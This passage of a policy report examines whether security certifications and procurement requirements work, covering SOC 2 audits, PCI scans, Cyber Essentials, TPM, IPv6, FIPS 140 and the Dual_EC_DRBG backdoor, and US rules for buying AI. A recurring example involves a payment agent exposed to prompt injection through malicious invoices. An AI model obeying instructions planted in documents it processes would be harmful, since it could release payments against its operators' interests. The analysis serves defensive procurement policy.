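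Most of the critics in that article work for established audit firms, which lose business to cheaper rivals, and none of them estimated how many reports are bad. Pawlicki, who also has an interest in the reputation of SOC 2, thinks most companies hire credible auditors, but also described the worst allegation, which is that tool providers promise clean opinions and write boilerplate reports that an accountant then signs without doing any examination.

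The AICPA followed up in May. Accounting firms that perform these examinations must undergo peer review, in which another accountant inspects a selection of their work. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) listed the hours spent on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA warned reviewers in the alert that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If the timelines look unreasonable, reviewers may now select about five engagements led by different partners and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. Work with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests counts as "nonconforming", which can lead to a bad review and required follow-up. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews early and help them choose which engagements to examine.

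Comparing reports is the right method, because a template is hard to recognise from one copy. The manufacturer sees only its own vendor's report, but a bank with hundreds of suppliers could make the same comparison using reports from one auditor. Peer review covers only enrolled firms, though, and Pawlicki's worst cases include accountants who haven't enrolled and signatories who aren't licensed at all. Those people are breaking state law, so it is the state authorities' job to catch them.

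### The accusations against Delve

The best-known accusations concern Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 that sells AI software for preparing audits. It promised to finish in days what usually takes weeks or months, and in January 2026 it told the magazine Inc. that it had over 1,000 customers (Inc., *The Delve Scandal*). In March an anonymous writer accused it of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 and steering customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, summarises the accusations and notes that liability may fall on the companies that relied on the documents.

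Delve denied all the allegations. In its first reply, *Response to Misleading Claims*, it argued that independent auditors test the controls and issue the reports, and that reports resemble one another because platforms use standard sets of controls. The second argument is fair for the controls themselves, since two companies can easily have the same password rule, but it would not excuse identical risk assessments or tests. Delve also said that customers get a draft report to edit before the auditor tests the controls. This is harmless if the draft contains only the system description, which the customer has to write anyway, but it would be a serious problem if the draft also contained the auditor's conclusions.

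In April Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, admitted in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had fallen short of its own standard while growing quickly. Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered customers free repeat audits and stopped all automation that involved audit work. Kaushik also blamed the accusations on an attacker who had bought the product under false pretences and stolen internal data. The data could be accurate even if it was stolen. The Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had parted ways with Delve. Some customers announced that they were moving to rivals.

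In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) still described the matter as allegations of cutting corners. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on them since, so they don't show how common fake reports are. Buyers still have a practical problem, because Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers in March, and many of those customers are vendors whose own customers have a report on file.

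### A test with planted flaws

The direct way to find out how much a certificate proves is to submit something faulty and see whether it passes. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) did this with the security standard for companies that handle payment cards. Shops that accept cards must pass a quarterly scan, in which an approved company tests their website remotely. Only shops with over a million transactions a year may also need an on-site audit.

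The researchers built a partly working online shop called BuggyCart with 35 flaws that they could switch on or off. Remote scanners could be expected to find 29 of these, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of the 29 before it could be certified. The researchers then bought scans from six services that charged $250 to $2,995 a year. Every service certified versions of the site that still had major flaws, such as sending sensitive information without encryption.

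The scanning companies failed in two ways. Sometimes their scanners missed a flaw. None of the approved scanners detected SQL injection or two other common weaknesses in web applications. Four general-purpose scanners also missed most of these flaws, which suggests that such flaws are hard to find from outside. In other cases the scanner found a flaw that should have meant automatic failure, such as a database open to the internet, but the company issued the certificate anyway. Better technology wouldn't fix this second problem. A conflict of interest may explain it, because the shop chooses and pays the scanning company, but the experiment can't rule out carelessness.

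Rahaman and colleagues also ran their own, gentler scan on 1,203 live shops and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. These shops are all supposed to pass regular scans, so many must have passed with serious flaws, developed them since the last scan or skipped the scans. The study doesn't cover on-site audits, which are closer to SOC 2, so its failure rates don't apply to SOC 2 reports.

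The experiment is still relevant to AI agents, because prompt injection is also hard to test from outside with a fixed set of attacks. In the earlier example, buyers had to detect more than 40% of paper compliance before vendors were better off implementing the real control. A test that almost never finds a certain kind of flaw adds almost nothing to that detection rate, however many vendors take it.

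### What audits check well

A SOC 2 auditor sees much more than a remote scanner does and is better placed to check ordinary controls that leave records. The auditor can check access by comparing a list of people who left the vendor with the list of active accounts, and change management by comparing the software changes that went live with the approvals on file. To fake the evidence for either control, a vendor would have to forge dated records in several systems.

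The length of the period covered by a Type II examination also helps. The nursing homes described earlier improved for a central inspection and slipped back as soon as it ended. A vendor might similarly start approving its changes a week before the auditor arrives, but the auditor samples changes from the whole period and will probably include some from before that week. This works only for controls that leave records. If the vendor kept no record of the agent's permissions in March, the auditor can't reconstruct them in September.

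Ordinary controls also protect the payment agent. A proper review of access rights would show that the agent's account can release payments, provided the account is in scope. Good change management would stop a developer from switching to a cheaper model without repeating the injection tests. A SOC 2 report that covers the agent is therefore decent evidence that the vendor can keep a permission limit in place once it has one, but much weaker evidence of how the model reacts to an invoice containing malicious instructions.

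### Which companies get certified

A certificate based on weak checks can be more common among careless companies than careful ones, though it could be useful if the reverse were true. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman studied a privacy seal that the company TRUSTe sold to websites. Using separate data on which sites were unsafe, he found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. He argued that this happened because TRUSTe gave out the seal without much checking and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable.

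Other evidence favours certification. In British insurance data, for instance, companies with the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate make fewer claims. But companies that choose to get certified may already have been more careful, so this difference could appear even if the certificate had no effect.

An invented example shows how both results can arise. Of 1,000 vendors, 300 are careful and have a 2% chance of a breach each year, and 700 are careless and have a 6% chance. Certification has no effect on either rate.

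| Certificate | Careful vendors certified | Careless vendors certified | Breach rate, certified | Breach rate, uncertified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to get | 240 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| Easy to get | 60 of 300 | 350 of 700 | 5.4% | 4.4% |

In the first row, certified vendors have 38% fewer breaches, which a hasty study would attribute to the certificate. The second row resembles the TRUSTe case. If fast, templated reports become common, SOC 2 will become less like the first row and more like the second. Buyers therefore have a good reason to care about the AICPA's warnings, even if their own vendors used a reputable auditor.

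A researcher measuring the effect of certification would have to compare similar companies, or follow the same companies before and after certification. A buyer choosing between two vendors has an easier task. The hard-to-get certificate helps the manufacturer pick a safer vendor even though earning it improved no vendor's security. That benefit disappears if every buyer demands the certificate and all 1,000 vendors obtain it, because the breach rate among certified vendors is then 4.8%, the same as for the whole market. The requirement can then reduce breaches only by making careless vendors more careful.

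## What happened when buyers demanded security controls before

Governments have made security demands of their suppliers for decades, so there is some evidence on whether such demands make careless firms more careful. The British government began requiring a basic security certificate from some suppliers in 2014. The US government has required tested cryptography since the 1990s, support for a new network protocol since 2005 and a security chip in new military computers since 2007. Vendors mostly supplied what these buyers asked for, but customers often left it switched off.

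### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government certificate covering five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, malware protection and prompt security updates. For the standard certificate, an organisation completes a self-assessment questionnaire, a board member signs the answers and an assessor reviews them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. Since October 2014, central government has demanded one from suppliers that handle personal information or provide certain technology products and services.

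The number of Cyber Essentials certificates issued each month grew from 500 in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024, according to the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which a research firm produced for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) reports that assessors issued 46,245 standard certificates and 15,185 Plus certificates in the year to June 2026. Its total of 61,430 counts every Plus holder twice, because an organisation needs the standard certificate to get Plus.

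Whether this is a lot depends on the comparison. In October 2024 The Record, a cyber security news site, noted that fewer than 1% of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate. But most British businesses have no employees. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), from a company that sells certification, compares the certificates with the number of businesses that do have employees:

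| Employees | Certificates, year to June 2026 | Share of businesses | Share a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 51.6% | 45.6% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 23.8% | 20.2% |
| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Under 10 | 16,555 | 1.4% | 1.2% |

These shares are a little too high because one company can hold several certificates, and the certificate count includes charities and public bodies that the business count leaves out. Even so, the scheme has clearly reached many large employers and very few of the smallest firms, most of which probably never sell to the government.

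In DSIT's survey of 606 current and former certificate holders in late 2023, 35% gave a contract requirement as their main reason for first certifying, and another 17% gave a customer requirement. Only 16% mainly wanted to improve their own security. DSIT's summary attributes the 35% to government contracts, but the answer respondents chose was just "a contract requirement", which could include private contracts.

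The reasons applicants give on their forms suggest a lower figure. In CyberSmart's tables for the year to June 2026, 5,736 applicants gave a commercial contract as their reason and 5,291 gave a government contract, together 24% of the total. Most of these applications were renewals, and a firm that first certified for a contract may have other reasons to renew. The largest group, 40%, wanted to give their customers confidence, and some of them were probably responding to pressure that was not written into a contract. A reasonable estimate is that between a quarter and a half of holders certified because a buyer required it.

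Infosecurity Magazine probably misread the data when it reported, in *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (2026), that no organisation had certified in the past year because a customer asked. The number of applications giving "required by a customer" as the reason fell from 94 in the summer of 2023 to almost none within a year, which suggests that the form stopped offering that option.

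Private buyers seem to have adopted the government's requirement. Commercial contracts are now a more common reason for certifying than government contracts, which were slightly ahead two years earlier. In DSIT's survey, 15% of certificate holders required the certificate from their own suppliers and planned to continue, and a third were considering it. By September 2026, more than 140 firms had signed a government pledge to require it in their supply chains. In theory, a shared standard should raise demand in this way, but it took over a decade.

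It is harder to tell whether the requirement changed anyone's security. DSIT's survey asked Cyber Essentials holders how far they would have implemented each of the five controls if they had never certified, and the averages ran from 8.4 to 9.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Firms are poor judges of this, but if their answers are right, the requirement mostly produced certificates for controls they wanted anyway. One large company told the evaluators that certification had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 machines at the end of their working life that nobody had been monitoring. The survey also reached 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001, a much more elaborate certificate, but had never held Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls.

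There is little sign that the listed controls crowded out others, as the published quality scores did in nursing homes. About three quarters of certificate holders reported taking precautions beyond the five listed controls, though a survey can't show that certification was the reason. A few of the 33 holders interviewed saw the self-assessment as a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts.

### The insurance figures

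The most impressive evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to claim. DSIT's evaluation cites 80% fewer claims among certified organisations than among those with the same policy but no certificate. The NCSC's latest figure is 92%, based on data from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate.

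Careful firms may be more likely to certify, which could explain some or all of these gaps. Suppose every certified firm is careful, every uncertified firm is careless, and the certificate has no effect. Careless firms would then have to claim 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times as often as careful ones to produce the 80% gap, and 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5 times as often to produce the 92% gap. In practice, each group surely includes both kinds of firm, so the difference would have to be larger still. A fivefold difference is believable, but a 12.5-fold difference is doubtful.

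Claims don't measure attacks directly, however, because a firm that received insurance free with its certificate might forget it is covered, while a firm that bought a policy probably remembers. Such and colleagues (2019), whose work DSIT cites, examined 137 vulnerabilities affecting 20 small and medium-sized firms and found that the Cyber Essentials controls fully dealt with 69% and partly with another 29%. The scheme therefore probably prevents some breaches, but the insurance figures are a bad guide to how many.

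The scheme has also become stricter about whether customers use the controls they have. Since 27 April 2026, an organisation fails automatically if any user lacks multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, on a cloud service that offers it, even for an extra fee. Krause, an assessor, writes in *Cyber Essentials update could put your public sector contracts at risk* that the rule is hard on workplaces with shared terminals, such as a station operations room or a volunteer-run charity shop. CyberSmart's estimated renewal rate fell to 85% in the quarter when the rule took effect, the lowest in its two-year series. The rate was 86% in the same quarter a year earlier, so the rule may not have caused the drop.

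### The Trusted Platform Module

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that stores cryptographic keys where ordinary software can't copy them. When the computer starts, it records a fingerprint of each piece of start-up software in the chip. The chip can then withhold the disk's encryption key unless the fingerprints match the expected ones. A thief who takes out the disk, or tampers with the start-up software, gets only scrambled data.

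In July 2007 the US Department of Defense (DoD) ordered its branches to buy new computers with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) chip wherever one was available, and to justify any exception in writing. The order, *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007), covered servers, desktops, laptops and handheld devices. It did not require anyone to use the chip. DoD's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) explains that DoD was buying the chip because "many future software products" would use it.

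Vendors had little trouble complying. Route Fifty's *Presumed sensitive* (2007) reported a month after the order that virtually all computers shipped to companies and governments already contained the chip. An executive at Wave Systems, which sold software for it, estimated that manufacturers had sold 50 million such machines. The order therefore can't have made the chip common. But DoD notes that some of the armed services already required it, and their earlier demand may have helped.

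DoD was buying TPM chips, but another of its requirements ruled out the best-known software for them. Microsoft's BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows Vista, could keep its key in a TPM. In March 2008 DoD told staff not to use BitLocker because it lacked a FIPS 140-2 validation, the government's approval for cryptography.

By September 2011 the chip was in more than 500 million PCs. That month, the US National Security Agency (NSA) hosted a conference on the technology, where a speaker asked everyone who thought it was ready to deploy to stand up. Wilson (2011) reported that nobody did, and that most enterprises had never turned the chip on. Dark Reading, the publication Wilson edited, elsewhere estimated that 99% of the chips were off, but it didn't name a source, so the figure is best read as "nearly all".

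The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the chip, blamed its own recommendation that users should have to opt in, which had led several large manufacturers to ship the chip turned off. Developers couldn't count on a working TPM, so they had less reason to write programs that used one, and without those programs customers had little reason to turn the chip on. Turning it on was also tedious. Microsoft's *Tip* for Windows 7 tells users to enable the chip in the firmware, initialise it in Windows and set an owner password. If this took ten minutes a machine, a company with 5,000 laptops would spend more than 800 hours on it.

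Microsoft ended the stalemate nine years after DoD's order. Under Microsoft's *TPM recommendations*, every new model of Windows computer since 28 July 2016 has had to include TPM 2.0, a newer version of the chip, and enable it by default. Windows 11, announced in 2021, made the chip a requirement for running the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows 11 enables security by design from the chip to the cloud* (2021) describes other protections that the company turned on by default at the same time.

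Microsoft's rule for manufacturers doesn't cover motherboards sold to people who build their own computers, and Microsoft's *Enable TPM 2.0 on your PC* says most of these still come with the TPM off. In 2024, NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* was still recommending uses for the chip beyond those that DoD requires.

### IPv6

The US government has pushed IPv6 through procurement for two decades, and the results are easy to see. IPv6 is a network protocol, a set of rules for addressing and sending data, rather than a security control, but it is still a useful test of using procurement to spread a technology. The older protocol, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for the growing internet, while IPv6 has about 340 trillion trillion trillion.

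In August 2005 the White House budget office told agencies to have IPv6 running on their core networks by June 2008, and to buy compatible equipment where practicable. An agency could show it had met the deadline by sending test traffic across its network. Many did so, then went back to IPv4. In December 2009 the government wrote the requirement into its general purchasing rules, and NIST set up a testing programme so that buyers could check vendors' claims.

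Vendors complied with the IPv6 requirement too. The main router manufacturers supported the protocol before most agencies had any use for it, and Windows Vista came with it turned on in 2007. But a purchasing rule for routers did not provide the other things an agency needed: network staff who understood IPv6, security tools that could inspect its traffic, and a reason to adopt it while IPv4 still worked.

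The budget office then set deadlines for using IPv6. Agencies had until September 2012 to make their public websites and email reachable over IPv6, and until September 2014 to upgrade internal systems that connect to the internet. Most public sites missed the first deadline, and the agencies responsible faced few consequences. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2020 that DoD had started moving to IPv6 in about 2003 and again after 2010. DoD abandoned both attempts because of security concerns, and a lack of trained staff also contributed to the first failure.

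In November 2020 the budget office changed its measure to the share of an agency's networked devices running on IPv6 alone. It asked agencies to reach 20% by the end of September 2023, 50% a year later and 80% by September 2025. Agencies couldn't meet these targets just by owning the right equipment. Fifteen years after the first order, 20% was still a sensible first target, which suggests that progress had been slow.

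Meanwhile, some mobile phone companies moved their customers to IPv6 without any government purchasing requirement. They were running out of addresses, so the change was valuable enough to them on its own.

IPv6 is a harder case than most security controls because an agency gains little from using it until others do. A limit on what a payment agent may do, by contrast, protects the manufacturer from the first day. A buyer of AI software should therefore get better results than these, as long as someone switches the limit on.

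### FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the pieces of software or hardware that encrypt data and generate keys. A vendor pays an approved laboratory to test its module, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart then review the results and issue a certificate. Agencies have to use validated modules to protect sensitive information, and since 2002 the law has not allowed them to waive the requirement. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

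This is probably the most strictly enforced of the four requirements, and vendors have obtained thousands of certificates. In an early NIST count of 164 modules, the testing laboratories had found security flaws in nearly half. Many phones couldn't meet the standard in 2008, and DoD hoped to use its buying power to "motivate vendors" to comply.

It is less clear what customers turned on, because many products have a separate "FIPS mode" that restricts them to approved cryptographic methods. In 2014, Microsoft stopped recommending the Windows version to customers outside government because it had concluded that the setting could block sound cryptography and cause software to fail, with little benefit to anyone who didn't need it for compliance.

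Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't predict. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved ways to generate them, including a flawed one called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. It uses two published points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. The generator multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the x-coordinate of the result. It then multiplies P by s and uses the x-coordinate of that result as the next value of s.

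The danger is that whoever chose the points could know a number d such that P = d × Q. The attack then works as follows:

- The attacker sees one block of output, which lacks 16 bits of the x-coordinate, and tries all 65,536 possible values for them. One of these gives the point s × Q.
- Multiplying that point by d gives d × s × Q, which is the same as s × P.
- The x-coordinate of s × P is the next secret number, so the attacker can predict everything that the generator produces from then on.

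Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out in 2007. Nobody outside the NSA knows whether the agency kept such a number. The generator was also far slower than the other three, so there was little technical reason to choose it. NIST nevertheless did not advise against it until 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden led it to do so. NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG from the standard in 2015.

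FIPS 140 allowed vendors to use any approved generator, so none had to choose this one, but approval made it respectable. The security company RSA made it the default in a widely used toolkit, and Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a deal to do so. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its product. The developers of OpenSSL, a free cryptography library, included the generator in their validated module because a paying sponsor asked for it. The standard allowed vendors to generate their own points P and Q, which would have removed the danger, but the developers learned that a module had to use the published points to be validated.

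In December 2013 those developers announced that their version of the generator had a bug that stopped it from working at all. OpenSSL's users were safe from the generator's own flaw only because of this bug. The module had passed its validation tests despite the bug, and nobody had complained, so apparently no customer had ever used the generator.

Validation can delay updates because a certificate covers only one specific version of a module. If the developer fixes a bug, the new version isn't validated until a laboratory and NIST have reviewed it. NIST has a faster process for publicly known security flaws, but its ordinary reviews have at times taken more than a year. In the meantime, an agency has to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a corrected one without a certificate. Under a similar system, the payment agent would be uncertified much of the time, because its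 vendor may change the language model every few months.

Validation doesn't guarantee sound cryptography either. In 2017, researchers found that Infineon chips, including many TPMs, had for years generated keys that an attacker could break. Some of these chips had FIPS 140-2 certificates.

### What separated success from failure

| Case | What the buyer could check | On by default? | Buyer's power over vendors | Was the deadline enforced? |
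| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Essentials | A certificate for controls in use, renewed yearly | The holder must have the controls running | Strong over government suppliers, weak over other firms | Yes, a supplier without a certificate can lose the contract |
| TPM | Whether the computer contained the chip | Mostly not until 2016 | DoD was a small part of the world PC market | For buying the chip; there was none for using it |
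| IPv6 | Whether the equipment supported it | Often in products, rarely across whole networks | Considerable over network equipment makers | Agencies missed dates for use without serious consequences |
| FIPS 140 | A public list of validated modules | Often a separate mode | Strong over anyone selling cryptography to agencies | Yes, with no legal waiver |

All four buyers asked for something that they could check at purchase, but some got better results than others because of what they checked. A computer's specification sheet looks the same whether its TPM is on or off, and a router that supports IPv6 looks the same in a network that never uses it. A Cyber Essentials assessor, by contrast, asks whether the firewall is running.

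The TPM is the best evidence for the importance of default settings. Nearly all of the chips went unused despite years of campaigns to educate customers, until Microsoft removed the need for customers to do anything. Microsoft also had more leverage over PC makers than DoD did. A PC maker that lost a military order still had its other customers, but one that couldn't sell Windows machines would lose most of its business. In the earlier rule, this means s, the share of sales that depends on the control, was close to 100%.

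Enforcement failed most clearly with IPv6, for a reason that also applies to organisations deploying AI. A procurement requirement binds the vendor. The vendors delivered, but the agencies missed the deadlines, and the government had no contract with its own agencies that it could cancel. Cyber Essentials avoids this problem because the government requires other organisations, its suppliers, to use the controls themselves and to prove their compliance again each year.

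FIPS 140 had a powerful buyer, a checkable requirement and strict enforcement, and these strengths also helped spread a bad random number generator and delay good updates. An effective requirement spreads whatever is on its approved list, so mistakes in that list do more harm.

None of the four cases is a controlled experiment, and four cases are too few to show which condition matters most. Each result also has another possible explanation. Careful firms may choose to certify, PC makers were already fitting the TPM, IPv6 was unattractive while IPv4 worked, and banks would have wanted good cryptography without FIPS 140. The British government had the best chance to find out more, because its 2014 rule applied to only some contracts. It could have recorded breaches among suppliers on both kinds of contract before and after the rule began, and compared the changes. The official evaluation started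 nine years later, too late to collect the earlier figures.

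## What governments require when they buy AI

The US government can put the same security requirement into thousands of contracts. One of its purchasing channels, the Multiple Award Schedule, had more than $51.5 billion in sales in fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Plans Refresh of Major GWACs by End of January*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the Schedule, put a contract clause for language models into force in October 2026. Congress has also told the Department of Defense (DoD) to write security requirements for its AI suppliers, but none seem to have appeared yet.

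### How a federal requirement reaches a supplier

A federal requirement usually starts as a law or a presidential order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, often follows an order with a memorandum on how agencies must carry it out. The memorandum binds agencies but not companies. To bind companies, the government normally writes the requirement into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing, or into the supplements that DoD and GSA add to it. These rules specify the clauses that contracting officers, the officials who sign contracts, must include. A company that signs must comply with the clauses, undergo any assessment they require, and pass the required terms down to its subcontractors.

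A requirement can change a lot between a presidential order and the contract clause that implements it. In July 2025 the president ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reported that OMB's memorandum of 11 December gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. GSA's first draft clause, released that March, repeated the neutrality principles in detail. The clause that took effect in October mostly replaced them with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity.

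Formal changes to the rules require public notice and comment. An agency can act sooner through a class deviation, which lets its contracting officers depart from the published rules for a whole category of contracts. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, told GSA's contracting staff that they could use the deviation text immediately and had to use it from a listed date. Formal rulemaking would follow.

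GSA adds new terms to existing Schedule contracts through a mass modification. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) warned that companies would have 60 days to accept the AI clause, and that GSA could decline to extend the contracts of those that didn't. A vendor that refuses therefore risks losing its place on the Schedule and sales to many agencies.

That threat is weaker if the sales bring in little money. A GSA official said at a conference that agencies could license leading language models for $1 or less, and Federal News Network reported that 43 agencies had signed up for AI tools through GSA's contracts. The margin on such a deal, which is what matters in the earlier rule for when a control pays, is close to zero or negative. The developers presumably expect to earn more from these customers later, so the government's leverage depends largely on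 that expectation.

### FedRAMP and CMMC

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) authorises cloud services for federal use. In its traditional process, a vendor implements a set of controls from SP 800-53, an outside assessor tests them, and federal officials review the results. Other agencies can then reuse the authorisation. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence. In August 2025, FedRAMP began giving priority to AI chat services for federal staff.

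AI companies could also sell through a cloud provider that already had an authorisation. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported in August 2025 that developers were using Microsoft's and Amazon's platforms this way while they waited for their own authorisations. FedRAMP is now close to a standard condition for AI sold through GSA, because the October clause generally requires government data to stay on agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services. But an authorisation mainly covers the cloud service's security. SP 800-53 doesn't name prompt injection testing or limits on an agent's tools, and NIST has not yet drafted its overlay for agents.

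The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is DoD's system for assessing contractors that hold certain kinds of unclassified information. Level 1 covers basic protections. Level 2 covers 110 requirements for more sensitive information, such as technical drawings, and Level 3 adds protections against the most capable attackers. DoD began adding CMMC to contracts in November 2025, relying mostly on self-assessments at first, and scheduled wider use of outside assessors for November 2026.

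CMMC already affects some AI purchases. Suppose the pump manufacturer sells to the Navy and sometimes receives controlled drawings by email from its suppliers. If the payment agent reads those emails, its cloud service holds controlled information and needs a FedRAMP authorisation at the "moderate" level or equivalent security. The manufacturer could avoid this requirement by giving the agent a separate inbox for invoices. The separate inbox would also limit what an attacker could extract through the agent, although CMMC has no requirements specifically about payment agents.

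### Sections 1512 and 1513 of the defence act

Congress's annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) covers DoD's use of AI, and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers the companies that supply AI to DoD.

| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What DoD must produce | A department-wide AI security policy and a review of current practice | A security framework, followed by requirements for contractors |
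| Who must follow it | DoD | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for DoD |
| Threats named | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering, data leaks, copying of models, malicious model files and supply-chain attacks | Insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, and exposure or theft of systems and data |
| Deadlines | Policy by 16 June 2026, report to Congress by 31 August 2026 | Status update by 16 June 2026, no deadline for the framework or the requirements |

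The section 1513 framework must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. As far as possible, DoD must base it on NIST's SP 800 publications and build it as an extension of existing programmes such as CMMC. DoD must then amend its acquisition supplement, "or take other similar action", to require contractors to follow the framework's practices. A contractor might therefore meet the AI requirements as an extra part of a CMMC assessment.

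Prompt injection appears by name only in section 1512, which binds DoD. It could count as tampering under section 1513, but a narrow reading of that term might cover only changes to the model or its data. Section 1513 doesn't mention limits on an agent's permissions either. DoD can include both in the framework, which would give its suppliers a clearer reason to build these controls.

Section 1513 addresses the theft of model weights. Ordinary buyers have little reason to pay for protection against it, but DoD has its own reason to care, because an adversary could use a stolen model against it. The section's definition of AI technology includes model weights, and DoD must give priority to the most capable systems, which attackers would most like to steal. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for intelligence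 and military work.

The section also requires DoD to consider the costs and benefits of new requirements for itself, for national security and for American technological leadership. In particular, DoD must weigh the reduction in security risks against slower AI development and deployment. It must also tailor requirements to each contractor's work, so a company that only hosts a model shouldn't get the same list as the one that trained it. The cost-benefit condition gives officials a legal basis for keeping the requirements light, but not for skipping them.

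In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect DoD to favour speed. They cite a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". They urge Congress to check that the cost-benefit analysis gives serious weight to risks such as tampering.

### What DoD has delivered so far

As of early December 2026, DoD does not appear to have published a policy under section 1512 or a framework or contract requirement under section 1513. It may still have met its deadlines, because it owed the status update and the August report to congressional committees, not the public.

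Judging by CMMC, the section 1513 requirements could take years to reach contracts. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) notes that CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019. It started to appear in contracts almost six years later. At the same pace, the section 1513 requirements would reach contracts in late 2031. DoD should be faster this time because it can extend a working programme instead of inventing one, but a vendor deciding what to build in 2027 can't rely on that.

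Other parts of the same act affect AI purchases. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban on DoD's use of AI from DeepSeek and from countries including China and Russia, with case-by-case waivers. It also describes an order to the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Under section 1533, DoD must develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and assess its major systems by January 2028. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. A payment agent used by 40 finance clerks could handle a great deal of money and still fall below that threshold.

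The House and Senate drafts of the fiscal 2027 act include provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within DoD, deploying agents quickly and at scale, and increasing competition among AI suppliers. The chambers were still negotiating when Basumallik and colleagues wrote in July, so the final text could differ.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill that Senator Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, defines incidents much more broadly. It includes attempted theft of model weights, poisoned data, altered system prompts and unauthorised actions by a model. This definition would capture some of the near misses that JPMorgan Chase's supplier terms leave out. But the bill's "covered contractors" are companies that provide frontier models to DoD, so it might not reach a small vendor that builds an agent on someone else's model. The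 bill went to the Armed Services Committee and is not law.

The White House has not filled the gap. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, covers frontier models, but developers participate voluntarily, so it doesn't create a procurement requirement. A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave DoD and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing processes so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

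### The GSA clause

GSA released its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on 6 March 2026. The draft applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a term it didn't define. In June, GSA published a revision limited to language models that process government data, and it issued the final text on 28 September. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* confirms that the clause has been in force since 19 October as a class deviation.

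| Subject | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When it applies | The contract is for AI capabilities | A language model processes government data | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, and the model receives or produces government data |
| Security incidents | Report confirmed or suspected incidents within 72 hours | Same deadline, including incidents at third parties that handle government data | Same deadline, but only for incidents that affect the model used and may affect government data |
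| Suppliers | The contractor answers for every company that provides the AI | Separate terms for four types of supplier | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors maximise use of US-controlled models | Same approach, with exceptions for some open models and components |
| Record of the model's work | Summary of steps, including sources and choice of model | Summary that the government can audit | Summary of recorded steps, available through an audit trail |

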